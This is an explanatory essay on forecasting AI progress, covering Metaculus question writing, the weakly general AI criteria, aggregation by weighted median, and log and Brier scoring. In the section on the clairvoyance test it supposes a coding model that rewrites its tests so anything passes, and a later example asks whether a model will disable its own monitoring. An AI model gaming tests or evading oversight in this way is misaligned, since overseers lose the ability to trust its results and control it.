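# Forecasting AI with Metaculus-style questions and with causal models

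## What are forecasting questions and world-models?

Forecasting means answering questions about the future in a way that people can later check. Governments, companies and researchers forecast elections, epidemics and prices, and since the mid-2010s a fairly small community has forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Its members want to know when machines will match people at some kind of work, and what could speed that up or delay it. Some collect probabilities from many people and publish the combined figure. Others write down what they think drives AI progress and calculate what those assumptions imply.

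Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether an AI system will carry out a research project from start to finish without human help before 2030. She can ask how probable this is and answer 35%. She can also ask what would have to happen for this and how fast each part is moving. Her answer is then a list: more computing power, better reliability on long tasks, money to pay for both, and no law that halts the work. In January 2030, anyone can compare the percentage with what happened. The list takes pages rather than one line, but it shows readers what to watch and which assumption to dispute.

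### Questions, crowds and scores

A forecasting question is a question about the future with written rules, called resolution criteria, for how and when someone will decide its answer. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, takes roughly three kinds of questions: whether an event will happen by a given date, when it will happen, and what value some quantity will have. In its guidance for authors, Metaculus rejects "When will the United States collapse?" as ambiguous and suggests asking instead for the country's score in the Freedom in the World report for 2050, a much narrower question whose answer people can agree on.

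Participants answer a yes-or-no question with a probability, and other kinds of question with a probability distribution over dates or values. The platform then combines the answers into a single probability or distribution, called the aggregate forecast. On Metaculus this is the Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The argument for combining forecasts is that people have different information and different biases, and the biases tend to cancel. Metaculus notes that they don't cancel if the whole group leans the same way. This could happen with questions about AI, since many participants may well read the same papers.

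Forecasting questions differ from opinion polls, which record what people want or feel and often have no right answer. Prediction markets also deal with questions that have a right answer, but their participants buy and sell shares in an outcome, and the price serves as the forecast. On Metaculus, people state their probabilities directly and build up a track record.

A track record needs a standard, and the most familiar one is calibration: of the events to which a forecaster gives 70%, about 70% should happen. Anthony Aguirre (2016), in *Predicting the Future (of Life)*, explains the idea with a coin and a lottery. Somebody who gives heads a 50% chance on every toss of a fair coin has excellent calibration and no idea how the next toss will land. The people who were certain that they would win a $1.5 billion Powerball draw had plenty of confidence and terrible calibration. A useful score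 therefore has to reward confidence and punish it when it is misplaced. The Brier score does this by taking the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and averaging over questions. Lower is better. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, use a forecaster who gives Bashar al-Assad a 60% chance of still ruling Syria at the end of 2016:

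- Assad stays: (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16
- Assad falls: (0 − 0.60)² = 0.36

Anyone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time, so a forecaster with real knowledge should end up below that. (Metaculus scores its forecasters by a different formula, built on logarithms.)

### World-models and causal models

A world-model is a person's or program's account of which things exist in a domain and how they affect one another. Most people who follow AI have one. They may believe, for instance, that more computing power produces better systems, better systems earn more money, and the money buys more computing power. A causal model is a world-model written down as variables and the effects between them, so that other people can check and change it.

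A simplified example with invented numbers shows how such a model produces a date. Suppose a system needs 1,000 times the effective compute of the best systems of October 2026 to do research autonomously. Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Suppose also that training computation grows fourfold a year and algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year. Effective compute then grows tenfold a year, so it reaches the required level in three years, and the system arrives in late 2029, just before the deadline.

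If investors lose patience and training computation stops growing, better algorithms have to supply the whole factor of 1,000. That takes ln 1,000 / ln 2.5, or about seven and a half years, and the date slips to 2034. A critic may add that researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so the freeze would slow algorithmic progress too. The model then needs another arrow, from computation to efficiency, and the date moves later still. Unlike a line drawn through past data, a causal model lets the modeller change one part and trace the consequences. The weakness of this model is that nobody measured the factor of 1,000. Actual models of this kind, such as Ajeya Cotra's "Bio Anchors" report of 2020, put probability distributions on their uncertain inputs.

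Written-down models are older than online forecasting. *The shared world model behind every forecast*, a product announcement from the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, traces them to 1966, when Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer built "cross-impact matrices" at the RAND Corporation. In these grids, the analyst recorded by hand how each future event would shift the probability of the others. In the 1980s, Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks gave the idea a formal basis. A person draws the graph of causes, and a computer passes evidence along its links. Both methods took a lot of expert time because someone had to update the grid or graph as the world changed.

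"World model" has a different meaning in descriptions of AI systems, where it refers to the internal representation that some agents use to predict the consequences of an action before they act.

### Judgment, statistics, and the inside and outside views

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), the technical report on a language-model forecasting system of the same name, draws the usual distinction between statistical and judgmental forecasting. Statistical forecasting uses tables of data, sometimes with simulation, to build a mathematical model of what might occur. Judgmental forecasting reasons from news articles, scientific reports and past experience to a prediction. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019), a review of the field, reports that statistical models typically beat intuition when data are plentiful and well structured, a result that goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954.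 When data are scarce, people can draw on similar experiences and scattered information that a statistical model cannot use.

AI falls between these cases. Researchers have long data series on computing power and test scores, but no past arrivals of human-level AI to study. A causal model of AI therefore combines statistics with judgment. In the toy example, a forecaster could estimate the growth rates from data but would have to choose the threshold by judgment.

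Forecasts also differ in whether the reasoning starts from the details of the case or from how similar cases turned out. The standard illustration comes from *Beware the ‘inside view’*, in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls leading a team in the 1970s that was writing a school textbook on judgment and decision-making. After about a year, he asked each member to write down how long the rest would take, and the answers clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years. He also rated their own team slightly below average. They carried on anyway, and the book took eight more years.

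The team had reasoned from its own plan and its progress so far, which Kahneman and Amos Tversky later called the inside view. Fox's second answer came from the outside view, which starts from how often each result has occurred (the base rate) in a class of similar cases (the reference class). Kahneman treats the base rate as an anchor, which the forecaster then adjusts for what is special about the case. He warns that it was surely a fluke that Fox's estimate came so close to the actual eight years, and that this proves nothing about the method. The argument for the outside view is only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies. LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* notes that people now use both terms more broadly.

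Someone forecasting AI can take either view. The toy model above is an inside view, since it works from the details of how AI systems improve. Nuño Sempere took the outside view when he looked at how often past technologies had gone through abrupt jumps. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* reports that he arrived at a 30% chance that AI will go through a large and robust jump, at a rate of perhaps 2% a year if it does. The difficulty with the outside view is choosing a reference class, since advanced AI could be counted as one more technology or as something closer to the arrival of a new species. Mellers and colleagues describe an old disagreement about whether a unique event can have a probability. Some thinkers doubt it, and others reply that every event is unique in some way and that everything depends on how one chooses the class. The training that Mellers and colleagues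 gave forecasters advised them to try several reference classes before looking at the particulars.

Both the outside view and the inside view can rely on judgment, since a person can use a base rate without any formal model. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of forecasters' written reasoning, has a category called "Statistical Reasoning" that includes both forming a comparison class to derive a base rate and building a statistical model.

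### Where the practice came from

Modern forecasting tournaments grew out of a problem in the American intelligence services, where analysts preferred to express probabilities in words rather than numbers. Mellers and colleagues give the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. During the planning, the joint chiefs of staff put the chance of success at about 30% and told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". The officer who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy seems to have thought it meant better odds.

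From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, paid five university teams to compete at forecasting world events. One question, from September 2011, was who would be inaugurated as president of Russia the following year. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, gathered over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 such events. Its leaders report that it won by a wide margin every year. They credit training, teamwork, a better way of combining forecasts and, perhaps above all, the search for talent. Each year the project named its top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters". If they had reached the top by luck, their accuracy should have fallen back towards the average in the next round. Instead they stayed accurate year after year, which is the best evidence from the tournaments that forecasting is a skill.

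Metaculus followed in 2015, founded by the physicist Aguirre, the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin and Max Wainwright, a former postdoctoral researcher. At about the same time, Aguirre had helped to start the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, and he wanted forecasts that would serve it. He wrote in 2016 that he was annoyed by experts who call a catastrophe "not very likely" and will not say whether that means 0.0001% or 10%. He proposed a "probability map" of possible futures. To estimate the risk of nuclear war, for example, forecasters might ask whether ethnic Russians will protest in Estonia, whether NATO will send more troops if they do, whether demonstrators will die, and whether the violence will then turn into a military conflict. If each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, multiplying them gives the probability of one path to war.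 The founding idea of Metaculus therefore already had much of the structure of a causal model.

Science News' *Website tests predictive powers of the hive mind* reported that Metaculus had only about 1,300 registered participants in its first years. In a check of about 2,000 predictions, events that users gave an 80% chance happened about 80% of the time. Users had given Brexit only a 32% chance, but one surprise is weak evidence about calibration.

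Aguirre was thinking about AI from the start. *The Crowd Sees Tomorrow Coming*, Jacqueline Ronson's profile of him, opens with his worry that AI might bring about the apocalypse, and he discussed how to predict AI progress in the Future of Life Institute's *The Art of Predicting with Anthony Aguirre and Andrew Critch* (2017). Metaculus's best-known AI questions are about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, will arrive. Aguirre told the podcaster Daniel Filan (2025) that the forecasts had been of little use to his institute. He said that once a question is well defined, hardly any decision depends on whether the answer is 70% or 80%, and that most of the value lies in working out exactly what to ask. He made an exception for AGI, because whether Metaculus shows 2030 or 2035 makes quite a big difference to what people in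 AI safety think about.

### Three positions on models and aggregates

Some critics argue that models should replace aggregate forecasts because a bare probability gives readers nothing to check or learn from. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, an essay by a co-founder of FutureSearch, comes close to this view when it argues that facts, reasons and models should be the primary output.

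Others would keep the aggregate forecast and support it with models, using them to choose the questions and show how the answers bear on one another. Deger Turan, the chief executive of Metaculus, leans this way in The Cognitive Revolution's *Scaling Superforecasting*. He distinguishes usefulness from accuracy, and he wants conditional questions, which are about the probability of one event if another happens, to help people build world-models.

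People who favor aggregate forecasts as the main tool reply that explicit models are hard to use when there are many variables and little data, which is when Metaculus considers forecasting most valuable. They see a good record of scored forecasts as what *Grading World Models* calls "compressed evidence" of whose beliefs fit reality.

Good forecasters in both camps usually have a world-model in mind, so the disagreement is narrower than it sounds. *Grading World Models* defends scored forecasts as a way to test such models. The FutureSearch essay says that the best forecasters often rely on simple ones, such as that defenders in war have a three- to fivefold advantage over invaders, or that a bill has a certain chance of passing each committee and each vote. The camps disagree about whether forecasters must write these models down, and about what a platform should publish once it has the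 numbers. Writing the models down takes a lot of time. The essay's author spent half a day on a single Supreme Court case that he had thought easy, building one historical model after another, and his forecast kept improving. Nearly all tournaments set at least 30 questions, because the organisers need that many to tell skill from luck, and few entrants can spare half a day for each.

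## How is a question about AI written so that it can be settled?

Anyone writing a question for Metaculus first chooses its type, which can be binary (yes or no), date, numeric or multiple choice. In a multiple-choice question, forecasters divide 100% among several options. Before Metaculus offered this type, it put rival options into a group of separate questions, where a forecaster could give three of them 50% each. Metaculus expects better forecasts now that the probabilities have to add up to 100%.

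For questions about dates and numbers, the author also sets the range that forecasters can choose from. The range should have an open end if there is even a small chance that the answer lies outside it. If the range for AGI's arrival were closed at 2060, a forecaster who doubts that AGI will ever arrive could not express that doubt.

### From draft to resolution

Under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, a question's author writes a background section of about 100 words or more, explaining why the question matters and what a newcomer needs to know. The author then writes the resolution criteria, which should define every term that people could dispute, name an authoritative source, and work through the borderline cases. Long, tedious details go in the fine print. The author should also name a fallback source in case the first one stops publishing.

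In its checklist for moderators, Metaculus assumes that people are forecasting the true answer, not what the named source will print, unless the question's author stresses otherwise. A question about the hottest year "according to NASA" is therefore about the actual temperature. Metaculus also advises against criteria that depend on someone saying particular words. Its example is a question about when the losing candidate in the 2020 US presidential election would concede. A politician under pressure will probably say something vague, and forecasters will then argue over whether it counts.

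Each question has three dates. Forecasting starts on the open date, after which Metaculus strongly discourages changes to the wording because people have already made forecasts based on it. Forecasting ends on the close date. The resolution date is when the author expects the answer to be known, and it's often just a guess. If a question is about an event that may happen at any time, such as a rocket launch, a forecaster who updates during the countdown has an unfair advantage, so the author can specify that the question closes retroactively at some point before the launch.

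Volunteer moderators elected by the community review the draft, typically within a week or two, and either approve it or send it back with comments. Only Metaculus's administrators can decide the answer later. They normally reject any question that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve, but they make exceptions for important ones.

### The clairvoyance test

Philip Tetlock, whose forecasting tournaments the previous section discussed, devised a test for draft questions. A question passes if a clairvoyant who looked into the future could say definitively whether its criteria were met. Metaculus lists "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" among the questions that do not easily pass.

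The clairvoyant could see every output of every AI system and still be unable to settle whether a model has a goal that its developer did not supply. Suppose a company trains a model to write code that passes a set of tests, and the model rewrites the tests so that anything passes. One observer says the model has a new goal, to get a pass by any means. Another says this is the goal the company supplied, since it rewarded passes. They agree on all the facts but disagree about what "goal" and "supplied" mean.

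A question can also pass the test and still be impossible to settle in practice. For example, a clairvoyant could count how many copies of a certain exam are in a model's training data, but a Metaculus administrator usually can't, because developers seldom publish the data.

### The "weakly general AI" question

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, tried to define general AI through tests that anyone could check. The question opened on January 18, 2020, and doesn't close until 2200. By late October 2025, about 1,700 people had forecast on it. It requires one system that can do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

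- **Conversation.** It reliably passes a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. In a Turing test, judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a contest of this kind.
- **Common sense.** It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as Winogrande. These are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun: if the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big, what is too big?
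- **Mathematics.** It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, from about 2015–2020. (In 2016 this meant 600 points.) It works from images of the pages, and its training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams.
- **A video game.** It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of real-time play.

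The system must also be "unified". It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress while it plays. This requirement is meant to exclude four specialised programs joined together. The author adds that it is not a test of introspection.

A public demonstration can settle the question, as can a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system could do all this. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. The date used is that of the first public description of the system and its abilities, even if the verdict comes much later. Metaculus's current guidelines rule out such a panel, because under them the administrators resolve questions and authors may not claim any of that authority.

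The question's headline has changed since 2020, but its tests stayed the same for at least the first three years. An early copy, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, defined "an artificial general intelligence" by the four criteria. It conceded that AGI is hard to define and that its bar was "arguably somewhat lower" than that of another question on the site. A copy from March 2023, Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), has a milder title, replaces "AGI" with "AI system" and drops the concession. The four criteria, the unified clause and the dispute rule are word for word the same. A careful forecaster therefore had no reason to change their predicted date when the title changed, but a reader who saw only the headline would have seen a forecast of "AGI" become a forecast of something less.

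### Which criteria have AI systems met?

In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four requirements as met. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. These are three different models, so even if he is right about each one, the question is not three quarters of the way to Yes. A newer model could probably do all three, but someone would have to show that it can.

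The individual items are open to dispute too. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one, with a judge who looks for the machine's weak spots. The prize no longer exists, and its last contest, in 2019, had a very different format, so anyone who wants to know what "the type that would win" means has to consult archived web pages. The SAT criterion's limit of ten exams is also a problem. Old SATs are all over the internet, so a model that learned from much of the internet has very likely seen more than ten, and on a strict reading its high score doesn't count.

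Most commentators regard Montezuma's Revenge as the obstacle. In *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, the blogger whybyfire argues that the question has been "resolved in spirit" since 2020 and that the game is the only criterion left. He tested this with Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser. Operator saw too poorly to play the original, so he built a much simpler platform game with a ladder and a grappling hook. It worked out the grappling hook with little help but got stuck on the ladder because it couldn't see that it was moving up. It finished after he told it to keep pressing "up". He concludes that Operator meets the criterion as originally intended. That conclusion is generous, since Operator needed coaching to finish one simplified game and the criterion covers 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge.

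Stronger evidence came in September 2026 from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions. The Atari criterion was meant to test roughly this ability to learn an unknown environment quickly. In the same month, an enthusiast called CozyBlaze had Astra play all of Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game, without human control. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the game was paused while the model was reasoning, and that the model received the player's position as well as screenshots.

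A similar run at Montezuma's Revenge would probably lead to a dispute. The position data would break the rule about visual input. The criterion allows the "equivalent" of 100 hours of real-time play, so it is unclear whether time counts while the game is paused. It is also unclear what "learn" means for a model that may have already read every walkthrough of the game. Unlike the SAT criterion, the game criterion doesn't limit what the system may have seen beforehand.

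Much of the delay may therefore have little to do with what AI systems can do. Someone has to run a single system through all four tests under the stated conditions and publish the result, or a developer has to declare that the system could pass, and neither brings in much money.

### The stricter question

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened seven months later, on August 23, with a higher bar, since its tasks need only be "completable by at least some humans". A March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* lists four criteria. The first is a two-hour Turing test that allows images and audio as well as text, with judges instructed to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine. The system must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 when given suitable robotics and written instructions. Finally, it must average 90% accuracy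 on a large collection of exam-style questions from many fields and solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark on the first attempt. The version that Matuschak quotes in his notes also includes the unified clause, with the model kit in place of the video game.

The wording is looser in places than that of the older question. A single demonstration of the robotic task, or a "sufficiently similar" one, is enough. The Metaculus administrators judge whether a Turing test was well designed. Someone also seems to have revised the text, since the question dates from August 2020 but specifies a "circa-2021" model car.

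The Ferrari makes this partly a question about robotics. The question would stay unresolved if software did the work of every scientist and lawyer but couldn't control a robot arm well enough to fit a small plastic wheel. The criteria could also be too easy to meet. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a play-money prediction market, gives the example of a rigid system that meets all the criteria but can't develop any truly new ability. The market stood at 76% for "too weak", but with only seven traders this is hardly evidence.

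### How specifications fail

Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, distinguishes ambiguous questions, whose rules don't determine an answer, from misaligned questions, whose rules answer something other than what the asker wanted to know. His example of ambiguity is a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a cultured-meat dish for under $100. As the deadline approached, the two sides needed an arbiter to decide what counts as a restaurant and what "regularly" means, and the arbiter was still unsure of the verdict after giving it.

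Many terms used in AI are open to interpretation. Metaculus ran a question on whether a major AI lab would claim in 2025 to have developed AGI. If the deadline had been a year later, the administrators would have had to decide whether a remark by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was a claim by the company or only his own opinion. After Astra's release, he said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither he nor Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who announced that AGI had arrived, specified a definition or a test.

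Other questions have clear terms but don't cover what happens. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* gives the hypothetical example of a question that resolves Yes if a journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than people. In the example, an article then finds this in a few domains and the opposite in most others. A real case is ARC-AGI-3, where Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The question "Will a model score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September 2026?" would have had two defensible answers. The question writer would have needed to specify the harness, which is hard to do years ahead if nobody has built it yet.

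A question can also resolve Yes for a reason unrelated to its purpose. Parallel Forecast gives the example of "Will an AI lab have been nationalized by 2024?", which could resolve Yes if the US government took over Ford for its car factories and Ford happened to own a research division for self-driving cars. The answer may also depend on something trivial. A forecaster estimating when a program will play Angry Birds at a superhuman level discovers that hardly anyone enters the yearly competition. Her date then depends on whether someone competent and well funded takes an interest, and tells readers little about how hard the game is for AI. Montezuma's Revenge now seems to have the same problem. It was a good test of exploration in 2020, but by 2026 much of the uncertainty may be about whether anyone will work on it.

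The threshold also matters. If a question requires AI to be able to do 100% of jobs, the last few unusual occupations could delay the resolution by years, for reasons of little interest. A threshold of 99.999% might give quite a different date.

The standard example of a question whose wording departs from its intent comes from the betting site Tradesports. The contract was on whether North Korea would launch a test missile that left its airspace by a certain date, with the US Department of Defense as the source of confirmation. North Korea launched the missile, but the department declined to confirm where it had flown, on grounds of national security, and Tradesports resolved the contract as No. Gil doesn't think choosing this source was an obvious mistake, since the department's statements normally do track launches. He also notes that the people who had forecast correctly lost their bets.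 The asker still got a useful forecast of the launch, because everybody had assumed that confirmation would follow. If forecasters expect that it may not, they start to forecast the confirmation instead of the event, and the asker gets a less useful forecast.

The more carefully forecasters read the criteria for the weakly general AI question, the more their date is about an Atari game and a defunct contest, and the less it tells someone who wants to know when AI will be able to do most office work. This is a drawback of making a question specific enough to settle. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* is an attempt to avoid it. It refers to the Metaculus question, but resolves Yes if "industry experts" agree in retrospect that the milestone has been reached. That is closer to what people want to know, but it put off at least one potential bettor, who wrote that he couldn't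 accept the rule because industry experts are biased. Another person bet on No because of Montezuma's Revenge and the unified system, as if the original criteria still decided the matter, so the two weren't forecasting the same thing.

### Detailed rules or stated principles?

A question writer can try to foresee every case and write a rule for it, or can state the question's purpose and leave hard cases to a judge. Accounting standards involve the same choice, with American standards leaning towards detailed rules and international ones towards principles such as consistency and full disclosure.

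The argument for principles is that rules go out of date, and questions about AI stay open for decades. Contests end, benchmarks turn out to have errors, and developers build systems that the rules don't cover. A narrow rule can also miss the event it was meant to capture. For example, a question on whether Congress will pass a gun bill identified by its number resolves No if the same text becomes law as part of another bill. "A bill such as this one" is less precise, but when it fails, the result is closer to what the asker cares about. Gil accepts that some ambiguity can help when good criteria are hard to find, provided that people trust the arbiter to follow the spirit of the question.

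The argument against resolving a question by its spirit is that forecasters then have to predict what the arbiter will decide. Some will not take part, because they find that dull or suspect that he has money on the outcome. People also disagree about what the spirit is. The blogger with the platform game thinks that weakly general AI arrived in spirit in 2020. Others consider Montezuma's Revenge essential, because without it the question would be about exams and conversation. An arbiter who followed the spirit could have picked almost any date between the ones these two views imply.

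A compromise is to follow the author's intention when the wording is ambiguous and the wording when it is clear, even if the result is unfortunate. This can be hard to apply, since a sentence that is clear to its author can puzzle another reader. Metaculus does something close to this with its default of the "true answer". The compromise also suits AI questions better than following only the wording or only the intention, because the author can name a test and, as in the Ferrari criterion, accept a sufficiently similar one. The question should then state the test's purpose from the start, so that an arbiter in 2035 doesn't have to guess it.

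### Several narrow questions instead of one

When a broad question fails the clairvoyance test, Metaculus recommends replacing it with several specific ones. "Will the US decline as a world power?" becomes three questions: whether the country will lose first place in the IMF's GDP rankings before 2050, whether the dollar will lose its status as the leading reserve currency, and whether publicly held debt will rise above 200% of GDP. An author could split the question about AI goals the same way, for example by asking whether a developer will report before 2028 that one of its models disabled its own monitoring without being told to, and whether an outside evaluator will reproduce the behavior.

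Gil names two drawbacks of this method. Forecasters have limited time, so more questions mean less thought for each, and they may care less about a proxy than about the thing itself. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), about learning the game in under 30 minutes, is a related but narrower question than the one on weakly general AI. One copy of its page lists 61 forecasters, compared with about 1,700 who gave a date for weakly general AI. That gap is large, although the two questions differ in more than breadth.

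Splitting a question also removes whatever held its parts together. Suppose Metaculus had asked about the four criteria separately. Readers would have seen years ago which one was slowest, and the combined question hides this. But four separate dates can't show when one system will meet all the criteria. If T₁ to T₄ are the dates on which any system first meets each criterion, and T is the date on which a single unified system meets all four, then

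T ≥ max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄)

and the probability that T falls before a given year can be no higher than the lowest of the four separate probabilities. It could be much lower. Mollick's tally, with a different model for each of three criteria, shows how the parts can come true while the whole does not.

The narrow answers also do not settle the broad question by themselves. Suppose the dollar keeps its status while the United States drops to second place in GDP. To judge whether the country has declined, someone has to decide how much each answer should count, and that requires a view of how the parts affect one another.

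## How do many forecasts become one number, and what does the scoring reward?

When a question opens, people start to forecast on it, and Metaculus has to turn their answers into one figure. Take five invented forecasts on whether an AI system will pass some demanding test before 2030. From oldest to newest, they are 20%, 30%, 25%, 60% and 50%. Metaculus keeps only the latest forecast from each person, numbers these from the oldest (n = 1) to the newest, and weights each in proportion to e^√n:

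| n | Forecast | Weight e^√n | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (oldest) | 20% | 2.72 | 9.3% |
| 2 | 30% | 4.11 | 14.1% |
| 3 | 25% | 5.65 | 19.3% |
| 4 | 60% | 7.39 | 25.3% |
| 5 (newest) | 50% | 9.36 | 32.0% |

The next step is to find the weighted median. From lowest to highest, the forecasts are 20%, 25%, 30%, 50% and 60%, and the running total of their shares is 9.3%, 28.6%, 42.7% and 74.7% for the first four. The total passes one half at the fourth forecast, so the Community Prediction is 50%. Without the weights it would be 30%. A median resists outliers. If the person at 60% switched to 99%, the Community Prediction would stay at 50%, while a simple average would rise by almost eight points.

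On a question with 1,700 forecasters, the newest 55 or so hold half of the total weight, so the figure depends mostly on what a few dozen people thought when they last visited. Metaculus's rule of thumb is that about √N people have to forecast or update to substantially move the figure on a question with N forecasters, which here means about 41. By default, Metaculus also withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster reaffirms it. The weakly general AI question runs for 180 years, so a forecast from October 2026 would stand for 18 years, until 2044.

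For questions about dates and numbers, each forecaster supplies a curve. For a date question, it shows the probability that the event will have happened by each date. Metaculus takes the weighted average of these curves, and the headline date is where the averaged curve crosses 50%. This can give a different answer from the yes-or-no method, even when people's beliefs are the same. If the five people above had drawn curves with probabilities of 20%, 30%, 25%, 60% and 50% for the event happening before 2030, the combined probability would be 42%, compared with 50% under the yes-or-no method.

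The averaged distribution shows disagreement that the headline median leaves out. In August 2025, the page for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) gave a median of April 2027, with the middle half of the distribution running from January 2026 to June 2030 and 2.3% of it beyond 2200. *Metaculus and medians* objects that a median hides the upper tail and the outlying forecasters who would stand by it, so readers can't work out an expected value. The objection is fair for forecasts of epidemic deaths, where the worst cases matter most. But a reply to the post points out that an expected date would be useless for the AI question. The 2.3% beyond 2200 has no upper limit, so the average could be almost anything.

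### When does the crowd beat its members?

Metaculus says that the Community Prediction does better than most of the people behind it because it is less noisy, less biased and more up to date. The first two advantages depend on people making different mistakes. Suppose each forecaster's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation ρ. The error of the average of N forecasts then has variance

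σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

The formula is for a mean, but a median behaves in much the same way. If the errors are independent, averaging a hundred forecasters reduces the variance to a hundredth of one forecaster's. If ρ is 0.5, the variance can't fall below σ²/2 however many people join, and two independent forecasters would already reach that level. Nobody has a good estimate of ρ for questions about the arrival of AGI. It could easily be high, because the participants may have read much of the same material.

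The Community Prediction can itself become a source that forecasters share. Metaculus hides it when a question opens, so that the first few forecasts don't anchor the rest. Once it is visible, anyone can copy it. A copy adds no information, but as the newest forecast it gets the largest weight.

Stale forecasts seem to be a smaller problem, at least from day to day. If forecasters were slow to react to news, a rise in the Community Prediction today would tend to be followed by another tomorrow. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* found slight momentum over one day on the largest questions, with an autocorrelation of perhaps 0.1 judged by eye, and none over two days. The author had little confidence that the result applies to any particular question, and it doesn't cover people who settled on a date for AGI years ago and haven't thought about it since.

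Metaculus long ran a system, the Metaculus Prediction, that calibrated each user's forecasts and weighted them by skill as well as recency. On questions that resolved in 2021, it was only slightly more accurate than the Community Prediction, with a Brier score of 0.107 against 0.108. Metaculus retired it in November 2024.

Metaculus stresses in *Less Noise, More Truth* that it doesn't run a prediction market like Kalshi. On a market, a trader who stakes $10,000 moves the price more than one who stakes $10, and she can then leave, because her shares still pay out if she is right. On Metaculus, nobody can buy extra influence, and a forecaster who stays away for a month loses some of her influence.

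### Why does honesty pay?

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* begins with a scoring rule that doesn't work, in which a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to what happened. Suppose she is forecasting whether a fair die will land on six. She believes the chance is 17%, and if she reports that, she scores 0.72 on average. If she reports 5% instead, she averages 0.80. If she believes the probability is q and reports p, her expected score is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). This is a straight line in p, so she can always maximize it by reporting 0% or 100%.

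The log score uses the natural logarithm of the probability instead, ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. She then expects

q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this expression is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p = q. The curve bends downward everywhere, so this point is the maximum, and her average score is highest when she reports what she believes. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. With the die, a forecast of 17% now scores −0.45 on average, compared with −0.54 for 5% and −0.50 for 30%.

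The Brier score is also proper, but Metaculus prefers the log score because it is more sensitive at extreme probabilities, where Metaculus expects many of the most consequential events to lie. Suppose an unlikely event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. The log score therefore penalizes overconfidence heavily. Moving a forecast from 99% to 99.9% raises the log score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it doesn't. To keep the losses finite, Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%.

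### Baseline and Peer scores

On a yes-or-no question the log score is never above zero, which many users found unintuitive. Metaculus therefore rescales it into two other scores. The Baseline score compares a forecast with a coin toss:

Baseline = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

Here p is the probability given to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50% scores 0, and complete certainty in the actual outcome would score 100. For a forecast of 80%, log₂ 0.8 is −0.32, so the score is +68 if the answer is Yes. If it is No, the forecaster gave the outcome only 20%, log₂ 0.2 is −2.32, and the score is −132. Metaculus publishes these figures. A person who believes the probability is 80% expects to score 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132 = +28 if she forecasts 80%, +21 if she forecasts 90%, and −34 if she forecasts 99%.

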